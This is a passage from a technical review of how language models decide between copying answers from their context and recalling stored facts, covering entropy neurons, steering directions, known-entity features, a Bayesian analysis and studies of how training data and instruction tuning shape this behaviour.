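To show that an internal signal actively controls copying, an experimenter has to find a component, or a direction in the activations, whose value tracks the model's uncertainty or the context's reliability, and then show that changing this value changes how much the model copies. The intervention is necessary because a correlation can't establish cause and effect. It also has to leave recall of the stored fact as strong as before, because weaker recall would increase copying under passive competition too.

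Experiments often meet one of these conditions without the others. *MemoReason* (2026) cites 2024 work in which activations predicted whether a model would copy or recall, but those activations may only reflect a process elsewhere in the model that controls the behavior. Researchers can also find a direction that looks like a signal but isn't necessary. When *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) removed a candidate direction for outdated knowledge from Llama-2, none of the model's 300 test answers changed.

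### Entropy neurons

Entropy neurons sit in the last feed-forward layer, after the attention heads have done nearly all of their copying and recall. Most neurons in that layer raise the logits of some tokens and lower those of others. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, showed that entropy neurons work instead through the normalisation step just before the logits. Leaving out some details, that step divides the final residual stream $x$ by its standard deviation $s$, and the matrix $W_U$ then turns the result into logits:

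$$z = \frac{W_U\,x}{s(x)}$$

An entropy neuron adds a vector that $W_U$ maps almost to zero. The numerator hardly changes, but $s$ grows, so all the logits shrink by the same factor. This is possible in GPT-2 small because $W_U$ maps about a dozen of the residual stream's 768 dimensions almost to zero.

Suppose "Italy" leads "France" by 3 logits, which gives it a probability of 95% if those are the only candidates. If an entropy neuron increases $s$ by 50%, the lead falls to 2 logits and the probability to 88%, but "Italy" is still ahead. In passive competition, the neuron divides $r - c$ by some factor, which moves the probability of copying towards 50% but never changes which answer wins.

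To check the mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues set neurons to their average activity while holding $s$ constant. Holding $s$ constant made no significant difference to the effect on the model's predictions for 100 random neurons, but it removed a large part of the effect for six entropy neurons. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) found the same pattern in GPT-2 Medium, where ablating the three strongest entropy neurons changed entropy far more than it changed which token the model predicted.

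Stolfo and colleagues tested the link to copying by giving GPT-2 small passages of 100 tokens, each repeated once. The model was much more confident the second time through, as expected from its induction heads, and the activity of four of the six entropy neurons changed substantially. When the experimenters stopped the strongest of these neurons from rising above its average activity during the first pass, the entropy of the model's predictions fell by up to 70%. That neuron therefore normally keeps the model from becoming too confident that a repetition will continue.

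They then disabled three induction heads by making them attend only to the first token. The neuron's activity dropped almost to its level in the first half, so copying by the induction heads affects the neuron. The heads are in layers 5 and 6 and the neuron is in layer 11, so it responds to copying that has already happened. It can reduce confidence in a copied token, but it can't strengthen or weaken the heads that copied it.

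Stolfo and colleagues also found *token frequency neurons*, which raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. These neurons can change which answer gets the highest logit. But they act on tokens regardless of where the tokens come from, so they would affect copying only when the context's answer and the stored answer differ in frequency.

### Ablating entropy neurons during a knowledge conflict

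Tighidet and colleagues tested whether entropy neurons suppress copying when the context contradicts a stored fact. They gave five models prompts like "Kentucky's official language is Japanese. Kentucky's official language is" and sorted the answers into recalled ("English"), copied ("Japanese") and neither. They then held a handful of entropy neurons (12 in Phi-1.5) at their average activity and counted how many answers changed category. For comparison, they did the same with 100 random sets of other neurons from the same layer.

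The table shows the share of answers in each category that switched to the context's answer, with the average for the random sets in brackets.

| Model | Neither → copied | Recalled → copied |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.3% (0.4%) | 0.0% (1.2%) |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2.0% (0.7%) | 0.0% (0.3%) |
| Phi-1.5 | 2.5% (0.3%) | 0.4% (0.2%) |
| Mistral-7B | 0.0% (0.3%) | 2.2% (0.6%) |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.2% (0.2%) | 0.5% (0.9%) |

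Tighidet and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons suppress copying. The first column supports this for every model except Mistral-7B. The second column is more relevant to knowledge conflicts because it counts the cases where copying replaced a recalled answer, but it gives weaker support. Ablating entropy neurons turned more recalled answers into copied ones than the average for ablating random neurons in Phi-1.5 and Mistral-7B, but fewer in the other three models.

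The "neither" category is also hard to interpret. Llama-3-8B correctly answered that the capital of Harney County is Burns, but this counted as "neither" because the model had answered "Oregon" without context. The ablation also changed 3.1% of Llama-3-8B's "neither" answers to the recalled answer, compared with 0.1% when random neurons were ablated, so it helped recall as well as copying.

The size of the effect depends heavily on how researchers switch the neurons off. Fixing GPT-2's entropy neurons at their average activity changed the category of 0.3% of all answers. Fixing them at their most common activity changed 93.8%, which looks more like damaging the model than removing a control signal.

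Entropy neurons are defined by their effect on the scale of all the logits, but that effect doesn't explain why the answers changed. The models in this experiment always output the token with the highest logit, and dividing all the logits by the same number can't change which token that is. The changes must therefore come from something else the neurons do, such as small direct effects on particular logits. One exception is that GPT-2, Pythia and Phi-1.5 add a fixed term after the division, so a change of scale can reorder answers that are nearly tied.

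I would therefore read the result as evidence that, in some models, a few neurons in the last layer restrain copying slightly.

The experiment provides little evidence about active control, because it did not compare well-known facts with obscure ones or measure whether the neurons' activity depends on what the model knows. Entropy neurons also seem an unlikely place for models to learn new rules for when to rely on the prompt. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found nearly the same entropy neurons in models before and after instruction tuning, although the two versions differ in confidence.

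### A vector for the relevance of the context

Farahani and colleagues looked for a signal by comparing two kinds of context. For each of 7,642 facts, they chose a false answer and had a language model write two sentences containing it, one relevant to the fact and one irrelevant. For example, Elkhorn Ridge is in Antarctica, and the false answer was "Americas". The relevant sentence stated that Elkhorn Ridge is in the Americas, and the irrelevant one described the Americas as a popular source of heirloom seeds.

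They ran a model on both sentences and averaged its activations over all the facts, separately for each kind of sentence. The difference between the two averages at a given layer and position is the *arbitration vector*:

$$v = \mu_{\text{irrelevant}} - \mu_{\text{relevant}}$$

They steered the model by adding $\alpha v$ to the residual stream. A positive $\alpha$ makes the context look less relevant and should favour recall, while a negative $\alpha$ should favour copying.

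Inducing copying worked best with $\alpha = -3$, while restoring recall worked best with $\alpha = +30$, ten times the magnitude. The vector induced copying when added at the tokens of the false answer, at the subject of the question or at the last token. It restored recall only when added at the false answer, and the text became much less fluent.

Their measurements of attention in Gemma2-2B suggest why. Any later head that attends to a false answer in the context can use it, so a small intervention is enough to direct attention back to it. To restore recall, the intervention has to block that attention before the heads carry the answer forward, and the stored fact must then be strong enough to outweigh the false answer. By the last token, it is too late to intervene because the model has already taken up the false answer.

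"Easier" here refers to force and side effects, not to the success rate. On PopQA, restoring recall in Gemma2-2B succeeded for up to 66% of questions, and inducing copying for up to 34%. The recall test also started from confident false statements, while the copying test started from vague ones such as "Official logs include the … entry", so the ratio of 30 to 3 is not a clean measure of how much stronger copying is.

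The vector encodes whether a sentence is relevant to the question, not how uncertain the model is. Both sentences in a pair concern the same fact and contain the same false answer, so the model's knowledge of the fact is the same for both and largely cancels out. Relevance is a reasonable basis for copying and could count as a signal of reliability. But it can't explain why a model copies more for *Supercock* than for *The Dark Knight* when the sentences are equally relevant.

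It is also unclear whether the models normally use this vector. A strength of $\alpha = 1$ equals the average natural difference between an irrelevant and a relevant sentence, and Farahani and colleagues found it too weak to steer the models. But they changed only one layer at a time, so a model could still use the signal if it is spread over several layers and positions. The prompt may also have shaped the vector, because it included an instruction to copy an answer from the context if there was one.

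### A direction that instructions can set

Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, found a signal that comes closer to controlling copying. They gave models a question, a false statement as context, such as "The capital of France is London", and an instruction either to use only the context or to ignore it. A model passed only if it answered correctly under both instructions. After fine-tuning on this task, Llama-3.1-8B passed about 90% of the time.

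The two versions differ only in the instruction, so the experimenters could look for where the model represents it. They replaced the last-token outputs of attention layers 12 to 16 with those from the other version, which was enough to switch the answer. Yet "London" became probable only after layer 24. The middle layers therefore seem to carry a decision about which source to use, and later layers supply the answer.

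They next searched layer 16 for a single direction that holds this decision. If $P$ keeps only the part of the residual stream along that direction, the swap is

$$\tilde{h} = (I - P)\,h_{\text{target}} + P\,h_{\text{source}}$$

They trained $P$ so that taking this one number from the source prompt would make the model answer the target prompt as if it had the other instruction. They could then delete the instruction and set the number by hand, using 6 to make the model answer from context and −6 to make it answer from stored knowledge. The fine-tuned model passed 83% of the time when controlled this way, compared with 95% when given written instructions. Using the same direction, the ordinary instruction-tuned model passed 73% of the time, though it had never been trained on the task. They found similar directions in Gemma-2 9B and Mistral 7B.

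This is good evidence that some models have an internal setting for which source to use, and that it forms before the answer does. The swap also used values that occur naturally, unlike the large multiples of the arbitration vector. However, Minder and colleagues suggest that layer 24 retrieves either the stored answer or the one in the context, depending on the setting, so the setting may change recall ($r$) as well as copying ($c$).

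They identified a response to instructions, but did not test whether ignorance changes the same value. A simple experiment would be to give the model false statements about famous and obscure films, without any instruction, and measure the value at layer 16. If it leans towards context for the obscure films, uncertainty may be one of its inputs. If it doesn't, any active control by uncertainty must work through another mechanism.

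### Features for known and unknown entities

Some internal signals do track what a model knows. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found them with a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. They asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong.

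Across all four entity types, one direction was active almost only on known entities, such as "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and another almost only on unknown ones, such as "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". Adding a large multiple of the unknown-entity direction made the chat version of Gemma 2 2B decline to answer almost every question.

These directions also affect recall. Two attention heads that carry facts from the subject to the last token attended more to known entities than to unknown ones. When Ferrando and colleagues added the unknown-entity direction to a known entity, these heads attended to it less. This makes it harder to choose between the two hypotheses. If the direction lowers $r$, a conflicting statement in the prompt will win more often even though the copying heads behave exactly as before. The signal of ignorance would then act on recall, and copying would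 still win by passive competition.

Nobody has shown that these features control copying. Ferrando and colleagues measured refusals, attention to the entity, and whether the model reported knowing the entity, but their prompts contained no competing answer for the model to copy.

Even the link to refusal now looks weaker. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026) repeated Ferrando and colleagues' steering of the unknown-entity feature on 400 questions about unknown entities, and the rate at which the model declined to answer for lack of knowledge rose from 33% to 79%. But that steering was about twice the size of the residual stream, far outside the feature's normal range. When the retest set the feature to a high but natural value, near the 95th percentile of its normal activity, the model's behaviour barely changed.

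In the original paper, however, refusals dropped sharply after Ferrando and colleagues edited the model's weights so that no component could write along the unknown-entity direction. This result may be compatible with the retest, because the edit affected every layer and position, while the retest changed the feature only at the entity's last token. The edit could also have removed other information that the model stores along the same direction.

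Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) provide a better precedent for active control in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They gave four models 1,000 multiple-choice questions, first without an option to abstain and then with one. A model's confidence in the first round predicted whether it would abstain in the second. This effect was about ten times that of the alternatives they tested, such as the topic of the question.

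They then built a vector for Gemma 3 27B from the difference between 25 questions on which it was confident and 25 on which it was not. The model answered all 50 correctly. Adding the vector made the model abstain less, and subtracting it made the model abstain more. These changes were small, at most 6% of the size of the residual stream.

So confidence can influence what a model does with a question, and it could in principle influence copying too. But Kumaran and colleagues defined confidence as the gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of abstaining, so their vector may partly encode the choice to abstain. A test of copying should avoid this problem. A vector built by contrasting copied and recalled answers would push the model towards one of them even if the vector had nothing to do with uncertainty.

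### The argument from equally flat predictions

The strongest argument against pure passive competition compares ignorance with open questions. Suppose that a token has a probability $p$, and that seeing it in the context adds $c$ to its logit. Its new probability is

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{c}}{1 - p + p\,e^{c}}$$

This depends only on $p$ and $c$, so a fixed copying term raises equally probable tokens equally. A model that copies less when a question has many right answers must therefore have a smaller $c$ for those questions. Weak recall can't explain the difference, because the initial predictions were equally flat.

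In the invented Vänern example, the hint raises the probability of "Sweden" from 0.4 to 0.9 after "Vänern is the largest lake in", which requires a $c$ of 2.6. It raises the probability of "a" from 0.4 to only 0.5 after "Vänern is", which requires a $c$ of 0.4. Ahdritz and colleagues found a difference in this direction in LLaMA models, and a much sharper one in the small transformer they trained on artificial questions.

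A defender of passive competition can reply that the copying signal depends on the form of the sentence rather than on whether the model knows the answer. An attention head could copy more strongly after "the largest lake in" even if the model knows the answer. The artificial questions don't rule this out, because each question was labeled with its type. They show that a transformer can learn to vary $c$, but not that it does so by detecting a gap in its own knowledge.

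Normalisation could also change the measured $c$ without any change in what the copying head does. It divides the head's output by $s$, along with everything else. If the residual stream is larger for open questions, perhaps because many components contribute to a well-understood sentence, the same output from the head adds less to the final logit. An experimenter who looks only at probabilities can't distinguish this from a change in copying. The same effect could influence comparisons of famous and obscure facts if strong recall makes the residual stream larger.

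The hint might also weaken the alternatives to the copied word. The experiments on "Berlin" showed that a false statement can weaken recall, and this may affect a weakly stored alternative such as "Norway" more than a firmly expected word such as "the". The calculation above would count this effect as extra copying.

The evidence is also narrow. LLaMA's selectivity depended on a marker between documents. Pythia copied almost regardless of the prompt, so it fits a constant copying term best of the model families, at least across these prompts.

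The argument and the effects of instructions and wording described earlier both refute the simplest version of passive competition, in which $c$ is the same for every prompt. The argument doesn't refute the narrower version, in which $c$ is roughly constant from fact to fact within one kind of prompt. The memory head in Pythia-1.4B gives that version some direct support, since reversing that head removed the effect of a country's frequency on copying. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) offers a looser parallel from models that had learned two contradictory answers in training. It found no single circuit that settles the conflict, and tentatively suggests that the model gives the answer with the stronger signal.

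The narrower version is simpler, and no published result on copying requires a broader one. But the experiments behind it are too coarse to rule out a moderate change in $c$, and a change of one or two logits would matter for facts that a model has only partly learned.

### An experiment that could decide the question

A good test would keep the wording fixed and vary only what the model knows. The prompt "The official language of … is" would work because it can be used for places with one official language or several. Belgium has three, so a model that knows this might divide its probability between Dutch and French. The model might be just as divided about an obscure territory with one official language because it doesn't know which language that is. If it copies more readily for the obscure territory, the wording can't be the reason.

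The experiment would then look for the cause:

1. Choose well-known and obscure facts of the same type, and insert false answers that are equally common and equally plausible.
2. Measure recall with a neutral sentence in the prompt. Jeripity Venkata cites tests on six models in which an unrelated passage made the model disregard its stored answer in more than 60% of cases, so recall measured without any context would be too high.
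3. Train a probe for knowledge on activations from a layer before the copying heads. Its labels should come from whether the model gives consistent, correct answers without context, and never from whether it copies.
4. Swap the value along the probe's direction between a well-known and an obscure fact, so that both values stay within the natural range.
5. During the swap, hold the outputs of the recall heads and the final normalisation at their original values. Otherwise the swap could weaken recall, as the unknown-entity feature seems to do.
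6. Record both the final answer and what the copying heads add to it, including the heads that copy by meaning.

The earlier numbers for the two films illustrate what each hypothesis predicts. Recall leads by 6 logits for *The Dark Knight* and by 1 for *Supercock*. Under passive competition, copying adds 3 logits for both films. Under active control, it adds 1 logit when the signal indicates a known film and 5 when it indicates an unknown one.

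| Prompt | Signal taken from | Copying under passive competition | Copying under active control |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Dark Knight* | *The Dark Knight* | 5% | 0.7% |
| *The Dark Knight* | *Supercock* | 5% | 27% |
| *Supercock* | *Supercock* | 88% | 98% |
| *Supercock* | *The Dark Knight* | 88% | 50% |

If copying results only from passive competition, the swap should leave it unchanged. If the signal actively controls copying, the swap should shift it in both directions. If both play a part, the shift would be smaller, and its size would show how much of the difference between the films comes from the signal.

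If nothing changed, the experimenter would need to check that the method can detect control. One way is to swap the direction found by Minder and colleagues, which should change the source of the answer in the same model. Swaps of the same size along random directions would show how much change to expect from simply disturbing the model.

A positive result would need one more comparison, because the probe might detect fame instead of knowledge. Many models can name the director of a famous film but not its editor. If the signal reflects knowledge and controls copying, its value should differ between those two questions about the same film, and swapping the two values should change how readily the model copies a false name for the editor from its context. A null result would be harder to interpret, because the model could store the signal in several directions and the probe would find only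 one.

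## Tracing the behaviour to training data

An experiment on a finished model can show how it resolves a conflict between recall and copying, but not why training produced a model that copies more when recall fails, or whether training favoured active control. Researchers can answer part of this by training small models on text with properties they choose. For large models, they mostly have to compare existing checkpoints (saved copies from different points in training), which can reveal a pattern but seldom its cause.

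### Why next-token training rewards copying

During training, a model predicts each token of a text, and the training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make the actual token more probable. If the model gave that token a probability of $P$, the loss is $-\ln P$. The slope of this loss with respect to the token's logit is $-(1-P)$, so the adjustment pushes the logit up in proportion to $1-P$.

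Suppose a document names a film's director twice. At the second mention, the model can recall the name or copy it from the first. Training pushes up the correct name's logit with a strength of one minus the name's probability. If recall alone gives "Christopher Nolan" a probability of 0.98, the push is 0.02. If it gives "Gus Trikonis" a probability of 0.02, the push is 0.98, or 49 times as strong. The push acts on everything that feeds into the logit, including the stored fact and the copying heads. But a stronger copying head helps with every repeated name, while a better memory of Trikonis directing *Supercock* helps with only one film. Most of the training signal for copying therefore comes from facts the model can't recall.

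This copying can extend beyond those facts. A head strengthened by training on obscure films will also copy the names of famous directors, and training doesn't penalise this as long as documents never contradict themselves.

### When copying is the better bet

Documents sometimes contradict themselves, so an ideal predictor has to weigh recall against the context. Let recall be right with probability $q$ and the context wrong with probability $p$. There are $K$ possible answers, and when either source is wrong, it is equally likely to give any of the $K-1$ wrong ones.

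Recall gives answer A and the context gives answer B. If A is right, then recall was right and the context made the particular error B, which has a probability of $q \times p/(K-1)$. If B is right, then the context was right and recall made the particular error A, which has a probability of $(1-p) \times (1-q)/(K-1)$. The number of alternatives cancels, and the odds for the recalled answer are

$$\frac{q\,p}{(1-q)(1-p)}$$

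Recall and context are equally likely to be right when $q = 1-p$. If the context is wrong 1% of the time, the model should favour recall only if recall is right more than 99% of the time.

| Recall is right ($q$) | Odds for recall when $p$ = 1% | Share of the odds for the context |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 to 99 | 99% |
| 0.99 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 0.999 | about 10 to 1 | 9% |

A model whose recall is right 98% of the time should still give the context's answer, at odds of about two to one. If the context is never wrong, the model should always give the context's answer, however accurate its recall is.

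The result assumes that the two sources err independently and that their errors are spread evenly. If there are 200 possible birth cities and half of all wrong documents say London, a document that says London is much weaker evidence, and the odds in favour of a recalled city with $q = 0.5$ rise from 1:99 to about even. The model also needs an accurate $q$, which its own probabilities may not supply, since models can give wrong guesses a high probability. And $p$ has to be the error rate of the text at hand, but a prompt written by a stranger may be far less reliable than the training documents.

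Taking logarithms turns the odds into a difference:

$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q} \;-\; \ln\frac{1-p}{p}$$

This has the same form as $r - c$, recall's lead minus a copying term. (Strictly, each term should also include $\ln(K-1)$, which cancels.) At $p$ = 1%, the copying term is 4.6 for every fact. If the context is equally reliable everywhere, passive competition with a fixed copying term is the best policy, and training does not favour active control. The best copying term varies only if the usefulness of earlier text varies, as in the synthetic task with fixed and resampled answers. It might vary in ordinary text too, but if pages about famous people contain fewer errors, the ideal model would copy *more* strongly for them, which is the opposite of what active control predicts.

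Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning*, add the effect of practice. In their theory, one predictor uses only stored associations and the other only labels in the context, and for each input the model follows whichever has the lower expected error. The error of the stored predictor shrinks with the number of examples $N$. With $C$ possible labels, its extra loss compared with a perfect predictor is roughly

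$$\frac{C-1}{2}\cdot\frac{\ln N}{N}$$

For ten labels, that is about 1.0 after 10 examples, 0.2 after 100 and 0.03 after 1,000. The context predictor's error can't fall below a certain level, because some of the labels in the context are irrelevant and more training doesn't remove them. Context is therefore the better source for rare items, and recall becomes better once an item has appeared often enough. Transformers trained on synthetic data and on images of handwritten characters behaved as the theory predicts. But Chan and colleagues built the choice between predictors into the theory as a gate, so the match in behaviour doesn't show that a transformer contains such a gate.

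### A model trained on invented people

The most direct evidence about text comes from Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge*. They trained an 8-layer transformer from scratch on biographies of 50,000 invented people, each with a birth date, birth city, university and major. The model trained on five paraphrased paragraphs about each person. The tests used a sixth paragraph as context and worded the questions differently again, so the model couldn't succeed by matching whole sentences.

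During training they repeatedly ran three tests:

- **Recall.** The model completed statements about people from the training set, without context.
- **Use of context.** The model completed statements about people it had never seen, with a paragraph about the person and paragraphs about two others in the prompt.
- **Conflict.** The model completed statements about people from the training set, with a paragraph that gave false values.

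They then varied three properties of the training text.

When each document contained a single paragraph about one person, the model learned to recall but never learned to use the context. When documents repeated information, with two paraphrased paragraphs about each of three people in shuffled order, the model learned to use the context first and then to recall. Kim and colleagues suggest that context use came first because one copying mechanism works for everybody, while recall has to be learned separately for each person.

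When the context contradicted what it had learned, the model trained on clean repetition consistently followed the context, even though it gave the right answers about its training set an average probability of 0.998 when it had no context. The derivation predicts this copying for $p = 0$, where the model should follow the context even if it recalls the answer very well.

Kim and colleagues next made the training documents inconsistent by replacing values in the leading paragraph with random ones, with a probability of 1%, 5% or 10%, and leaving the later paragraph correct. At 1%, the model still followed the context early in training, but it switched to its stored answers as recall improved. In their account, the error rate limits how reliable copying can be, and recall eventually exceeds that limit. This fits the derivation, since the model's average probability for the right answer was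 0.997, above the 0.99 at which the context and the stored answer are equally likely to be right. The switch came sooner at higher error rates.

As a side effect, the model became worse at using the context for people it had never seen, and by the end of training it answered only 31.5% of those questions correctly. An ideal predictor would still copy from the context for these people, because it has no stored answer about them and the context is right 99% of the time. But by then the model could recall all the people in its training text, so hardly any training examples still rewarded copying. Its attention had moved from the answer in the context to the name in the question, even for people it had never seen. Kim and colleagues think the copying circuit decayed from disuse, though they did not test this by intervening on the circuit.

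*Skew.* In ordinary text, a few people appear constantly and most appear rarely. Kim and colleagues imitated this with a Zipf distribution, in which the person at rank $k$ appears in proportion to $1/k$. The most common person then appears 50,000 times as often as the rarest, and the top 5% account for about 74% of all appearances. This kept copying alive, as the accuracy on unseen people at the end of training shows:

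| Inconsistency | All people equally common | Skewed frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 31.5% | 84.0% |
| 5% | 16.8% | 63.9% |
| 10% | 14.1% | 57.4% |

When the training data had 1% inconsistency and mentioned some people more often than others, the model copied from the context when it was uncertain. It came to follow recall for the most common 5% of people but kept following the context for the rarest 5%. For some rare people, it could give the right answer without a context but still copied a false answer when the context contained one. Copying is the better choice if recall is right less than 99% of the time.

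The model relied more on recall as its confidence rose only when the training data had both inconsistency and skew. With inconsistency alone, it was about equally confident about everybody, so its choices could not vary with confidence. With skew alone, it mostly followed the context at every level of confidence. The comparison sorted facts into ten equal bins of probability, and the last bin covers everything from 90% upwards, so it cannot show whether the switch came at 99%.

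The skew also had to be moderate. With a flatter distribution (an exponent of 0.5 instead of 1), the use of context decayed again. With a steeper one (an exponent of 2), most people appeared too rarely for the model to learn them, and recall never developed. Recall also failed to develop when Kim and colleagues kept frequencies equal but raised the number of people to 100,000 or 200,000, probably because the model ran out of capacity.

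Kim and colleagues changed one property of the text at a time and trained a new model on each version, so their results are causal. They show what kind of text makes a small transformer copy when it is uncertain, but not whether its copying term is fixed or varies from person to person.

Kim and colleagues found the attention heads that contributed most to using the context and scaled their output while the model answered conflict questions about common people. The model trained on skewed text without inconsistency recalled the true answer 19.5% of the time. Removing the heads' output raised this to 88%, so the model had stored these facts and copying had overridden them. The model trained with 1% inconsistency copied only 1.75% of the time, and doubling the heads' output raised this to only 17.5%. Training on inconsistent text therefore greatly changed the balance between copying and recall.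 But this is a comparison of two models, so it doesn't show whether a single model actively controls copying from one fact to another. A natural next step would be to measure how much the same heads contribute for common and for rare people, which would take little compute in a model this small.

More repetition in the training data doesn't always make a model rely more on copying. In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) mixed short sequences of random tokens, each followed by an exact repeat, into the ordinary training text of models with 0.13 to 1 billion parameters. This made induction heads more active, but removing the strongest ones did the most damage, in relative terms, to models trained on ordinary text alone. The added sequences seem to have spread copying over more heads without making the models depend on it more. Ordinary text already contains a lot of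 repetition, so this result doesn't contradict the contrast between one paragraph and two.

### How the two strategies compete and share parts

Copying and recall can also affect each other's development. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues studied this in a two-layer transformer that labelled handwritten characters (*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, 2025). Each sequence showed two labelled characters and then a third for the model to label. The third was always the same character as one of the first two, usually in different handwriting. Each character also kept the same label throughout training, so the model could either copy the label beside the matching character or memorise the 12,800 labels.

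Singh and colleagues swapped the two labels in the context to see which strategy was dominant. Early in training, the model gave the label that now stood beside the matching character, so it was relying on the context. Later it gave the label it had learned, but it still relied on the context. It used its stored knowledge to find that label among those in the context and then copied it. When that label was missing from the context, the model did barely better than chance.

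In both strategies, the same second-layer heads attended to a label and copied it to the output. The strategies differed in the first layer. Early on, its heads marked each label with the character before it, as in the Dursley example, so the second layer could find the label by matching characters. Later, these heads attended to their own positions instead, and the second layer found the label through stored associations.

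Singh and colleagues confirmed this by swapping weights between checkpoints. Giving every checkpoint the second layer of the final one hardly changed the model's behaviour, except at the very beginning of training. When they froze the first layer partway through training, the behaviour stopped changing from that point.

Because the strategies shared parts, they helped each other as well as competed. When the labels changed from sequence to sequence, only copying by matching could work, and the model made almost no progress for a long time. It learned quickly once Singh and colleagues gave it the second layer of a model that had finished training on fixed labels. But a model that had fully developed the late strategy never switched to the early one.

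A small mathematical model reproduces this sequence. Let $E_1$ be the error of the early strategy, which depends on the parts $a$, $b$ and $c$, and let $E_2$ be the error of the late strategy, which depends on $d$, $b$ and $c$. Training minimises

$$(E_1 + \mu)\,E_2 + \alpha\,\lVert a \otimes d \rVert^2$$

The parts $b$ and $c$ represent the shared second layer. The last term is large only if $a$ and $d$ are both large, so the two versions of the first layer compete. Because $d$ has 160 numbers and $a$ has 20, the late strategy takes longer to learn. The constant $\mu$ is a small error that the early strategy cannot remove. In simulations, $a$ grew first, then shrank towards zero as $d$ grew.

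The small disadvantage seems to come from having to match two different images of a character. When Singh and colleagues used the same image for the example in the context and the character in question, the early strategy persisted. The same happened in a 12-layer model. Names in ordinary text often recur in the same form, which should help copying persist.

Because the second layer is shared, a head's output isn't enough to identify what controls copying. The output looks the same whether the head attends to a token because of a match in the context or because of a stored association. GPT-2's L10H0, which moves words for both copying and recall, is a similar case in a language model. However, the switch that Singh and colleagues found happened once, over the course of training, and for all characters, so it doesn't show that a model can make such a switch from one prompt to the next according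 to how uncertain it is.

### Similar patterns in Pythia and OLMo

Nobody has retrained a large language model many times with different amounts of repetition, inconsistency and skew. Kim and colleagues instead looked for the same sequence of events in Pythia and OLMo, two families of models with public checkpoints. They asked the models for the capitals of real countries, with and without a false capital in the prompt. They also invented 100 countries and their capitals to test whether the models could use context about something new.

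Pythia-6.9B developed much like the small model. It learned to use the context before it learned to recall capitals. When the two conflicted, it first followed the context and later shifted towards recall, but it remained good at answering questions about invented countries. Pythia models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters all shifted this way, and the larger ones ended with a stronger tendency to recall. OLMo-7B developed similarly.

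This agreement is encouraging but correlational. Pythia's training text was repetitive, inconsistent and skewed throughout, and no comparison model was trained on text without any of these properties. Recall also improved during training, which alone would make the model favour recall in more conflicts, even if the copying term stayed fixed. The result also depends on the prompt. The finished Pythia-6.9B gave the real capital in 87% of these conflicts, but in only about 30% when tested on Ortu and colleagues' prompts, which repeat their wording.

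### What instruction tuning changes

Most people use models that have gone through instruction tuning, which is further training on requests paired with good responses. Kim and colleagues compared Pythia-6.9B and OLMo-7B with versions tuned on Tulu, a public collection of such examples. After tuning, both models mostly copied the false capital from the context. The share of conflicts in which they gave the real capital fell from 0.87 to 0.18 for Pythia and from 0.55 to 0.21 for OLMo.

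Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) had reported what looks like the opposite in *Context-Parametric Inversion*. As they tuned Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B, the models' reliance on the context first rose and then fell, while scores on standard tests kept improving. They used three tuning collections, including Tulu, and every 50 steps they tested the models on conflicts between the context and what the models had already learned. These included biographies with altered details, passages about fictional events (one makes Johannes Kepler the author of the *Iliad*) and instructions to end a famous saying with the wrong word. On the fictional passages, Llama-2's context-following rate rose from 40% to almost 90% during tuning on Tulu, then declined.

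Goyal and colleagues attribute the decline in context reliance to the mix of training examples. Some questions can't be answered without the text, such as which instrument Emmy plays, when the text says Emmy loved the violin. If the text and question are about Einstein, the model may already know the answer. Early in tuning, the Emmy examples have the higher loss, so they dominate the updates and train the model to use the context. Once the model gives their correct answers a high probability $P$, their gradient, which depends on $1-P$, becomes small. The Einstein examples then matter more, and the model can reduce its remaining loss on them by relying on what it knows. They prove, under simplifying assumptions, that attention in a one-layer transformer shifts first towards the context and then back towards the subject.

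Another test of the explanation changed the tuning data for Llama-2-7B. Removing the 5% of examples that mentioned countries or capitals did not prevent the decline on questions about capitals, so new facts learned in tuning were not the cause. Keeping only examples that came with a context did not prevent the decline either. Removing the quarter of examples whose answers the model could predict best without the context nearly eliminated it. These results are causal evidence about tuning a 7-billion-parameter model, but not about its original training.

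The two findings may be compatible, even for Pythia and Tulu. Kim and colleagues compared the start of tuning with the end, while Goyal and colleagues tracked the changes in between. If reliance on context rises steeply and then falls only part of the way back, it is still higher at the end. Averaged over the conflict tests, Llama-2's reliance went from about 30% to 60% and then down to about 35%, so comparing the endpoints would have shown a small rise. The size of the change would also depend on when tuning stopped and on the questions. A base model recalls the answers to short questions about capitals well, so its reliance on context has a lot of room to rise.

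Timing can't explain everything, because some comparisons of models before and after instruction tuning show a fall in context-following. *Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) compared three newer base models with their released instruction-tuned versions, presenting each false claim either as one sentence or as a coherent passage. The table shows its context-following rates beside those of Kim and colleagues.

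| Model | Source | False claim | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B | Kim and colleagues | Capital | 5.3% | 77.7% |
| OLMo-7B | Kim and colleagues | Capital | 38.9% | 71.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Pandere and colleagues | One sentence | 67.5% | 26.3% |
| | | Passage | 98.3% | 95.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | Pandere and colleagues | One sentence | 64.5% | 22.0% |
| | | Passage | 100% | 87.8% |
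| Gemma-3-4B | Pandere and colleagues | One sentence | 87.0% | 36.9% |
| | | Passage | 99.7% | 99.2% |

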